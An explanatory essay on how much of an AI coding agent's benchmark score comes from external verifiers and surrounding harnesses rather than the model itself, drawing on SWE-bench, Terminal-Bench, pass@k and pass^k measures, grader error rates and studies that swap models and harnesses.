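# How much of an AI agent's reliability comes from external verifiers rather than the model

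## What a verifier is and the three places it affects an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results before it chooses the next one. Agents have earned many of their most impressive scores in programming and mathematics, where a test suite, proof checker or answer key can usually determine whether the result is right. Anything outside the model that does this is called a verifier. A high score therefore reflects the verifier as well as the model, and it is not obvious how much each contributes. Predicting how agents will do at work that has no verifier requires at least a rough estimate of the two contributions.

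A small bug in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, illustrates all the parts. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django compared each username with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python allows one line break at the end. Replacing `$` with `\Z`, which doesn't allow one, fixes the bug and changes two lines of code.

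*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 repairs like this one, from 12 Python projects, into a test for language models. The Django bug is also in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened for fairness. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and must return a patch, which is a set of edits.

Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, describe two agents at work on it. One began by looking in a folder that did not exist, then found the right file and changed both patterns. It wrote two test scripts, which crashed because they lacked Django's settings. A third script tried the patterns outside Django and printed that both now rejected a username with a trailing line break. The agent submitted its patch at that point, without ever running Django's own tests. The other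 agent made the same edit, compared the old and new patterns on sample usernames, and ran the 494 tests that Django already had for its login code. All 494 passed. (They presumably passed with the bug in place too, so they were good evidence that the edit broke nothing and no evidence that it fixed anything. The comparison of patterns supplied that.)

The model in these runs is the trained network alone, with fixed weights. It only produced text, some of it commands. The harness is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools that carried out the commands, the memory handling, the retries and the rule for when to stop. Many papers call it a scaffold. An agent is a model running in a harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the two working together. The maintainers of the SWE-bench leaderboard therefore also run every model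 in the same deliberately minimal harness, with little more than a command line.

Grading happens after the agent has finished and relies on hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a proper repair, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. A patch has to pass all of them. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the test file, contains the decisive test for the Django bug. It gives both username checks the word "trailingnewline" followed by a line break and requires an error from each.

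Both agents' patches should pass, though they differ from the human fix. Grosse had suggested also changing the symbol at the start of the pattern. Both agents did so, but the Django developers kept the old symbol after confirming that the change made no difference. This doesn't affect the result because the hidden test, as a good test should, checks which usernames are accepted rather than how the pattern is written.

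A model could also pass this task by recalling the solution from training, in which case neither the verifier nor the model's debugging skill would explain much of the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which examined whether models had seen the benchmark in training, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human fix for this task from little more than its ID.

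### Training, the run and the grade

A verifier is anything outside the working model that judges its output. This includes test suites, proof checkers and answer keys, as well as model judges, which are second language models that grade the work where no mechanical check exists. The first agent's home-made script is a borderline case, because the Python interpreter produced the result but the model chose what to test.

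In the Django task, the hidden tests were used for grading, and the 494 existing tests were used during the run. A verifier may also have been used months earlier to train the model. Developers now commonly train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier scores the model's attempts and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the score.

These three places matter separately because a verifier changes the score differently in each. In training, it changes the model's weights, so the improvement remains if the verifier is later removed. During a run, the weights stay fixed, but the output may change because a failed test sends the agent back to try again, or because the harness collects several attempts and submits the one the verifier rates highest. That gain is lost if the verifier is removed. At grading, the model and its output are already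 fixed, so the verifier affects only how many results are counted as correct.

The verifier used for grading can have a large effect on an agent's score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, which included a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the grader's share of the 53-point gain is unknown, but none of the gain came from the model's weights.

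A verifier can affect an agent's score in training, during the run, and in grading, and measuring each effect takes a different experiment. Measuring the training effect would require training two copies of a model, one with the verifier's rewards and one without, and comparing them. For the run, it is enough to take one model and switch the verifier off. For grading, one marks the same finished work again, more carefully. The three effects can differ in size. A model that gains nothing from running tests while it works might still have gained most of its ability from tests used in training, and an experiment that only switches tests off during the run would not detect this.

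An agent's score becomes misleading when one verifier does two of these jobs. If a harness ran the hidden tests on five attempts and submitted one that passed, without disclosing it, the published figure would look like the success rate on a single try. It would actually measure how often at least one of five attempts passes, which is a much easier standard.

### One try, the best of several, and every time

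How much more generous the scoring is depends on three measures. Suppose an agent's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds: p.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed: p^k.

The same model can score 60%, 99% or 8%, depending on how its attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.6, its pass@1 is 60%. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

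The 99% chance that at least one of five attempts is correct helps only if someone or something can tell which one it is. A random pick from the five is still right only 60% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) notes that pass@k is a ceiling on what any method of picking can achieve, and that only a perfect verifier is sure to reach it. A perfect verifier, which papers often call an oracle, accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. In this example, it adds 39 points to the score, but only when combined with the four extra attempts.

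The 8% is closer to what most people mean by reliable. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built on simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k because an airline wants its refund agent to follow the rules on every call, not just one in five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests at Princeton, report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they examined, and say that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

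Evaluators don't know p in advance, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They usually estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k of those runs that contain only successes, and pass@k as the share that contain at least one.

The formulas apply to a single task, so applying them to a benchmark average can give the wrong result. An agent that averages 60% might have a 60% chance on every task, or it might always solve six tasks in ten and never solve the other four. In the second case, pass@5 and pass^5 are both exactly 60%, and a perfect verifier adds nothing. Real agents fall somewhere between. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns that averages hide these differences and gives the example of an agent with a 20% chance on three-quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Its average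 is 35%. Applying the formula to that average gives a pass@5 of 88%, whereas working task by task gives 75%. So a pass@1 score alone is not enough to work out how much a verifier could add.

### When the verifier is wrong

Most verifiers make some errors, and two rates measure them. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

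A false fail can happen when tests require something the task doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench Verified task, from the Python code checker pylint, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the bug report. OpenAI points out that a patch that fixes the bug but gives the function another name crashes the tests and counts as a failure. False passes come from tests that check too little. In an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers identified thin test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision identified it in 4.1%. Both figures count tasks where a wrong patch could pass, so they aren't false-pass rates. Measuring how many wrong patches do pass requires independently establishing which patches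 are wrong.

If an agent is right with probability p, and the grader has false-pass rate a and false-fail rate b, the reported score is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. With p = 0.6, a = 0.15 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, the same as the agent's true success rate. The grader failed one correct patch in ten but passed enough bad ones to make up the difference, so a score that looks accurate is weak evidence that the grading is accurate.

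Errors do more harm when the verifier picks among attempts. Suppose the 60% agent again gets five tries, and the verifier accepts every correct output but also half of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 60 correct and 20 wrong, so an accepted attempt is right 75% of the time. If the verifier's errors are independent, more attempts won't raise that figure. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall from pass@k, here 24 points, the generation-verification gap. They also note that model judges tend to have high false-pass rates, and false passes are the errors that cause the gap in this example.

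### Why checking can be easier than producing

All of this assumes that judging an answer takes less work than finding one, which is often true. Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only means confirming that it keeps the printed numbers and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. A child can do this, and a computer does it instantly. The rules are complete, everyone agrees on them, and the finished grid contains all the evidence needed to check it.

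A company's strategy for entering a new market is hard to verify. Writing a plausible one is fairly easy, especially for a language model, but judging it takes much the same knowledge of customers and rivals as writing it did. Waiting for the outcome takes years and yields a single result, which also depends on luck and what competitors did, and the company cannot go back and try the other plan. The directors may not agree on what would count as success. A model judge could grade the document in seconds, but nobody could calculate its false-pass rate, because nobody has a list of which strategies were wrong.

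Software falls between these two, nearer to sudoku, partly because people have worked to make it easy to check. The Django repair can be checked in a fraction of a second only because Django's developers spent years building a test suite and then wrote extra cases for this bug. Ease of checking also affects which tasks end up in benchmarks. Jimenez and colleagues say that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard for models and easy to verify, and they chose coding partly for that reason. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that the best-known scores for agents come disproportionately from work where verifiers are good and easy to run.

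People who study these scores disagree about how to divide the credit. Some argue that much of it belongs to the surrounding system, meaning the harness and the verifiers that catch the model's mistakes. Others give most of it to the model and expect the harness to matter less as models improve. Still others think verifiers contributed mainly during training, and that much of what now looks like the model's own ability came from them.

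## The view that the surrounding system earns much of the score

Leaderboards for agents usually print a model's name beside each score and leave out the harness that helped produce it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this credits models with gains that came from harnesses. On long tasks, and among frontier models of similar ability, they call the harness "often a stronger determinant of agent performance than the model it wraps". If one company tests its model in a well-built harness and another tests a rival model in a crude one, readers will attribute the difference in scores to the models, and may decide what to buy or which research to fund on that basis.

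The argument starts from the model's lack of memory between steps. At every step, the harness has to assemble the model's input from the task, some of the history, the tool descriptions and the latest results. If the harness leaves an important file out of that input, or reports a crashed command as a blank result, the model lacks the evidence it needs to detect the problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models make fewer mistakes, but they say that recovery from a mistake depends on the harness and doesn't improve with a better model. That goes too far, because an agent with a command line can reopen the file or try the command another way, much as the first Django agent did when its scripts crashed, and a better model is more likely to do so.

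The formal thesis is more modest. It is that the variance in scores from running one model in many harnesses is often comparable to, or larger than, the variance from running many models in one harness. An experiment that varied both and found more variance from models would count against the thesis, provided that the tasks were long and the models closely matched.

### The same model in different harnesses

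Much of the evidence comes from putting one model into two harnesses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues did this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), with 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, they compared SWE-agent, a harness designed for repairing code, with their own general-purpose harness. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Using results from the same leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The largest gap, for OpenAI's o4-mini, was nearly 48 points.

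The general-purpose harness was poorly suited to fixing bugs, and these gaps partly reflect that. The differences are smaller between serious coding harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI, which found that the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart when all used the standard harness, so attributing the 55.4% to the model alone would greatly overstate Opus 4.5's narrow lead.

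Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, comparing three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness showed the model its whole history and never retried a failed tool. The improved one compressed the history, simplified the tools and retried some failures. The full one added checks on the agent's work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

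| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Each model came first in one of the three harnesses, which is awkward for anyone who wants a single ranking. (Kimi K2.6's lead in the middle column is half a point, or one attempt in 200, so the reversals deserve less weight than the overall pattern.)

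Zhang and colleagues found that harness variance was nearly eight times model variance, but their design made a result like this likely. They picked three models that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and deliberately built three very different harnesses. They don't claim that the ratio would hold elsewhere. The experiment does suggest that a team with a crude harness and a choice of similar models should probably fix the harness first.

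Gaps between mature harnesses can be much smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found pass rates no more than 8 points apart, although some used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task as others. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping one production harness for another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

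It is also unclear whether better models need their harnesses less. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that they would, then tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions with short, checkable answers. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by as much as 28 points between harnesses, and the model gained more from the structured ones than Anthropic's two smaller models did. But the 28 points exclude runs that hit a software defect, and counting those as failures halves the gap. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the remaining gap. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points on the same questions.

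*EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, provides contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of them in OpenAI's Codex harness and 13.0% in Qwen Code. GPT-6 Sol scored higher in both, passing 39.0% and 32.5% respectively, so the gap between harnesses shrank from about 15 tasks to five. This compares only two harnesses, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows that a stronger model sometimes makes up for a weaker harness.

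### Making room in a small context window

Most of these comparisons change dozens of things at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) changed fewer by running one harness in two configurations. Both configurations used the same weights, tools and time limit. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, and the 169 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Lewis capped the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, at 20,480 tokens.

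In the plain configuration, the harness added every command and result to one transcript. When the transcript filled the context window, the run ended, even if the patch was half finished. A single test log or large source file can take up much of a window that size, so many runs ended while the agent was still reading, before it had changed any code.

The other configuration began trimming once the text filled half the context window. It kept the four newest tool results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, allowing fewer characters as a result aged. In one Django run it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512 and saved the full version outside the context window. It also detected stalled work, such as the same command failing repeatedly, and sent the model a message to try something else. It did this with mechanical rules and used no second model to summarise the history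 or judge progress.

The managed configuration completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the plain one. It solved 34 tasks that the plain one missed, and missed 5 that the plain one solved. Lewis then applied the same settings, without retuning, to three other models. Devstral's solutions rose from 22 to 53, Nemotron's from 16 to 25, and Qwen3.8's from 32 to 54.

The benefit depended on the shortage of space. With a window of 43,008 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 76 tasks in the plain configuration and 87 in the managed one. At 262,144 tokens, where almost no run filled the window, it solved 102 and 101. So a larger window was worth 59 extra solutions to the plain configuration, and careful management of the small window recovered about half of that. (Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so comparisons between them are less secure than comparisons within each.)

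These results are good evidence that a harness can stop a model from using ability it already has. They are weaker evidence about leading commercial models, which Lewis didn't test in this comparison and which usually have much larger context windows. Longer tasks could fill those windows too, but that would need a separate test. Each task also had only one run per configuration, and the totals don't show whether the trimming or the stall messages helped more. The managed agent took about twice as many steps to reach its 29 extra solutions, 6,517 against 3,280, largely because the plain agent so often ran out of context.

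The main change was to what the model could read, while the verifiers stayed almost the same. Both agents could run the same tests, and the stall detector checked for repetition but did not judge whether the code was correct. However, the managed configuration corrected the form of some test commands, and its longer runs left more time for testing, so part of the gain may have come through tests.

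### Models that propose and verifiers that guarantee

An older argument gives most of the credit to the verifier itself. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. On standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Asking GPT-4 to check itself didn't help. In one test, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. Checking its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

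Their alternative, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics checks it. For planning problems, one critic can be VAL, a program that checks each step against a formal description of which actions are possible. If a critic finds a fault, the harness reports it to the model, which tries again. The loop returns a plan only when every critic that tests correctness has accepted it. Kambhampati and colleagues count unit tests among such critics, so a coding agent that must pass a test suite before it can submit works similarly.

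In Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks using permitted moves, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. With VAL's feedback, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. The 12% average covers several kinds of problem, so comparing it with the 82% would exaggerate the gain. Some of the improvement would probably have come from retrying without feedback, since GPT-4 had up to 15 more attempts and the verifier stopped at the first correct plan.

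When Kambhampati and colleagues disguised Blocks World by giving its objects and actions misleading names, the same loop solved only about 10% of problems. VAL worked as well as before, but the model rarely proposed a correct plan. If the formal description is right, VAL guarantees that any plan the loop returns is correct, however weak the model. The loop can return a plan only if the model proposes a correct one. The verifier therefore deserves nearly all the credit for preventing wrong plans, while the verifier and the model both contribute a good deal to the number of problems solved.

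The group's view of models has since softened. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and described it as a much better source of candidate plans than any earlier model. o1 still failed on harder problems and often produced plans for problems that had no solution. It also seemed to benefit more from a verifier's feedback than earlier models had, which suggests that a better model can need a verifier less and still gain more from using one. The flat claim that language models can't plan reflects the models of that period. The guarantee has held up better because it doesn't depend on models being weak.

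The guarantee of correctness depends on a verifier that never passes a wrong answer. VAL comes close because the rules of a planning problem are complete. Test suites don't come close, so in the same loop they can catch some of a coding agent's errors but can't guarantee that its code is correct.

### Gaps that come from the connection to the benchmark

Some large harness effects have little to do with how well an agent works. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose harness, on 350 repair tasks in eight groups of programming languages. With the same model, GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks when a minimal adapter connected it to the benchmark and 71.2% when a full adapter did.

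The minimal adapter required the model to write its patch as text, in a format that needs exact line numbers and exact copies of the surrounding code. A small error makes the whole patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly, then used Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to produce the patch. Such failures fell below 1.5%. About three in five of the minimal adapter's patches that did apply solved their task, which isn't far below the full adapter's score. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from errors in writing the patch, often when the model had already found a repair.

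The test environment can also inflate a score. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the environments still contained the project's later history, including the fix written by a human. After they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw dropped by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.

With the adapter problem solved, they compared seven harnesses on three models and still found real differences. Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, scored from 38.5% to 62.8% depending on the harness. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each varied by about 10 points. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by 18 to 33 points, much more than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because these models differed much more in ability. The share of the variation that comes from harnesses depends heavily on which models and harnesses a study compares.

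### How much of the harness effect is verification

The harness includes much more than verifiers, so a large harness effect can owe almost nothing to the verifier. Zhang and colleagues list eight same-model comparisons and note which parts of the harness changed in each. They name verification in only one, where the score rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, but the prompts changed there too. Another comparison changed the whole harness, and the remaining six changed things such as tools, context and logging. In one of those six, the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

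Their own experiment comes closest to separating the effects of the system's parts. Averaged over the three models, moving from the minimal harness to the improved one added about 5 points, mainly through better handling of context and tools. Moving to the full harness added about 5 more, through checking and recovery. Errors in the run logs plausibly explain the second gain. With the improved harness, agents sometimes submitted a patch that fixed the bug but broke something else, or treated a test command that ran no tests as a success. The full harness often caught these errors before submission. The second gain was 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. It also includes the effects of returning to an earlier state after an error and of the model reviewing its own steps, so not all of it came from external verifiers.

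Kapoor and colleagues offer broader but less conclusive evidence. On three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to check their results, such as writing unit tests or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may well have helped, but agents may also be more likely to check when a task is going well, or easier tasks may be easier to check. We can't distinguish these explanations by comparing finished runs.

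A verifier can also improve a harness before the measured run begins. Zheng and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method that repeatedly rewrites a harness, guided by test scores. Starting from their weakest harness, it raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points, and the improved harness would keep those changes if the verifier were later switched off. But they scored the method on the same 350 tasks that had supplied its feedback, so they warn against treating the gain as a fair comparison with the other harnesses.

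## The view that the model earns most of the score

Most of the comparisons so far kept the same model and changed its harness, often to a very different one. People who give the model most of the credit prefer to compare many models and harnesses at once, to see which accounts for more of the spread in scores. Public leaderboards roughly allow this, because some entries share a model and others share a harness.

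### Splitting an agent's ability into parts

Item response theory, developed for exams long before coding agents existed, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. It measures that gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has 1 and an 88% chance has 2. The same gain in ability therefore raises the success rate much more on a task that an agent solves half the time than on one it almost always solves.

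Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied this to coding agents by treating an agent's ability as the sum of a model's ability and a harness's ability. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Bulut added a term for the particular pairing:

log-odds of solving a task = model effect + harness effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The model effect is how much a model raises or lowers the log-odds compared with an average model, whichever harness it runs in. The harness effect is the same measure for a harness. The pair effect is what those two leave unexplained. For example, a harness whose developers tuned it for Claude might do better with Claude than the separate effects predict. Task difficulty lowers every agent's log-odds by the same amount.

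Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of success, its harness adds 0.5, their pairing subtracts 0.2, and the task's difficulty subtracts 0.3. The log-odds are then 1.0, which is a 73% chance of success. If the model moves to a harness that subtracts 0.5, with no pairing effect, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the chance of success to 55%.

Bulut estimated these effects from the task-by-task results of a whole leaderboard. The model's share is the variance of the model effects divided by the combined variance of the model, harness and pair effects. That total excludes task difficulty, so the shares describe only differences between agents.

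Most pairings of model and harness appear only once, so the pair effect also includes luck and anything the labels leave out. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, an audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three entries with identical labels, all pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a harness from the software company EPAM. The entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The harness had presumably changed between submissions.

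### Shares on two leaderboards

Bulut applied the equation to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The "crossed" rows include only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models.

| Runs included | Number of runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
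| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% for harnesses in the first row is hard to trust. Of the 111 models on that leaderboard, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model. If a company enters its own model in its own harness and solves 70% of the tasks, a strong model in a mediocre harness would explain the score just as well as a mediocre model in a strong harness. The method still has to divide the credit, and for most entries the split is determined by its assumption that model effects and harness effects each follow a bell curve.

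To get around this, Bulut kept removing runs whose model had only one harness, or whose harness had only one model, until no such runs remained. In the remaining 35 runs, which cover 10 models and 10 harnesses, the model's share rises to 81%. With so few runs, the estimates are uncertain, ranging from 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence. More than half of its models appear in several harnesses, and most runs include five attempts at each task. Across all 143 runs, the model's share ranges from 82% to 93% and the harness's from 4% to 14%. Bulut also estimated the model effects from runs outside Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, and compared them with the same 25 models' results there. The correlation was 0.95, so a model's standing in other harnesses strongly predicted its standing in Terminus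 2.

Bulut also held back some runs, estimated the effects from the rest and predicted the missing scores. For 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and harness had each appeared before, but never together, the full equation was off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the harness didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the harness helped a little, cutting the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

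### How much a small share can matter

Variance squares differences, so comparing shares of variance makes the smaller effect look even smaller. Bulut estimates for the 35 crossed runs that replacing an average model with one that is one standard deviation better raises a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Doing the same with the harness raises it to about 72%. The model clearly matters more, but most developers would still want the harness's 22-point gain, even though its share of the variance is only 14%.

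The shares also depend on how much the models differ. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and the weakest solved 0.4% of the tasks while the strongest solved 79.2%. With that much variation between models, a large model share is as unsurprising as the small one that Zhang and colleagues found among nearly tied models. (Years of progress can't be the whole explanation, because the Terminal-Bench runs span only about seven months and the model's share there is higher.)

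Liu and colleagues analyzed the SWE-bench leaderboard a few months before Bulut did, but compared ranges instead of variances. Across 20 combinations of 10 harnesses and 7 models, they estimated a gap of 37.6 points between the best and worst harnesses and 47.9 points between the best and worst models. By this measure, harness and model look much closer in importance than in Bulut's analysis. But a range depends only on the two extremes, and they warn against treating these figures as causal effects or shares of variance.

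Both analyses found that the pairing of model and harness matters. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, in EPAM's harness, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that harness and 38% or 39% in two others. Because the order of the harnesses changes from model to model, a fixed correction for each harness could not make a ranking of models accurate.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives the model view less support. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split its results in a similar way and couldn't tell whether models or harnesses varied more. They also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses, usually a general-purpose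 one and one built for that benchmark. Even an unlimited number of tasks would improve the reliability of the model rankings by about 0.10 at most.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Nobody designed these leaderboards as experiments. Teams choose their own models and harnesses, and a team that can afford the best model may also build a better harness. Many entries are also single runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified with nothing changed, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 3-point gain from a new harness could easily be luck. (Some gaps are far too big for that. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one of their harnesses and 34.9% in the other.)

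Liu and Han designed their study around this problem. They ran seven models in three production harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and reran every model in at least one harness without changing anything. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions. Claude Code adds tools for reading and editing files, shortens the history when it gets too long, and sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step.

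All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447. The table gives the percentage of the larger set that each agent solved, averaged where there were two runs. The Claude Opus 5.5 row covers the 391 tasks the model completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
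| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

Each of four models was tested on three pairs of harnesses, giving twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the difference between the two harnesses was at most 5 points, at 90% confidence. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart. Within each harness, the strongest model scored more than 20 points above the weakest.

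Liu and Han also counted the tasks that flipped, meaning the agent solved them in one run and failed them in another. A rerun flipped a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. If each harness were better at particular tasks, the same wins should recur when both harnesses run again. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run and only one solved it in the second. It was the same harness both times in only 5 of those cases, about what chance would produce.

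The harnesses could still have an effect, because a comparison on only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. A comparison on the larger set would usually detect a difference of about 5 points, but even there a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did equally well in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in the first run, but OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead in the second. Anyone who had seen only the second run could have reported a statistically significant harness effect.

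### When the pairing matters

Two pairings departed from the general pattern, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Based on the run logs, this seems to be because OpenCode limits the length of each response and doesn't ask the model to continue after cutting one off. That ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but told the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. Raising OpenCode's limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits the explanation but isn't statistically significant.

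With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. On the larger set, the two agents were less than 2 points apart. A developer would probably reject OpenCode after testing it only with Qwen3.8-27B, but choose it after testing it only with DeepSeek on the hard tasks.

Such pairings may matter more as developers train models alongside specialised harnesses. Ge and colleagues predicted results well by assuming that model and harness abilities simply add up, but they warn that this kind of training may make the assumption fail. A harness can also have a very large effect on one model in one test even when its average effect is small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) split the variance in 60,112 safety test results and found that the harness had a negligible effect on average. Yet changing the harness shifted a DeepSeek model's result by as much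 as 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What the harness does to the cost

Harnesses differ more clearly in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in the Goose harness and 50% in OpenCode, but it used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode. Changing the model within a harness moved the pass rate by 4 to 10 points, about as much as changing the harness, but hardly affected token use. The study ran each combination of model and harness only once, so most of the pass-rate differences could be noise.

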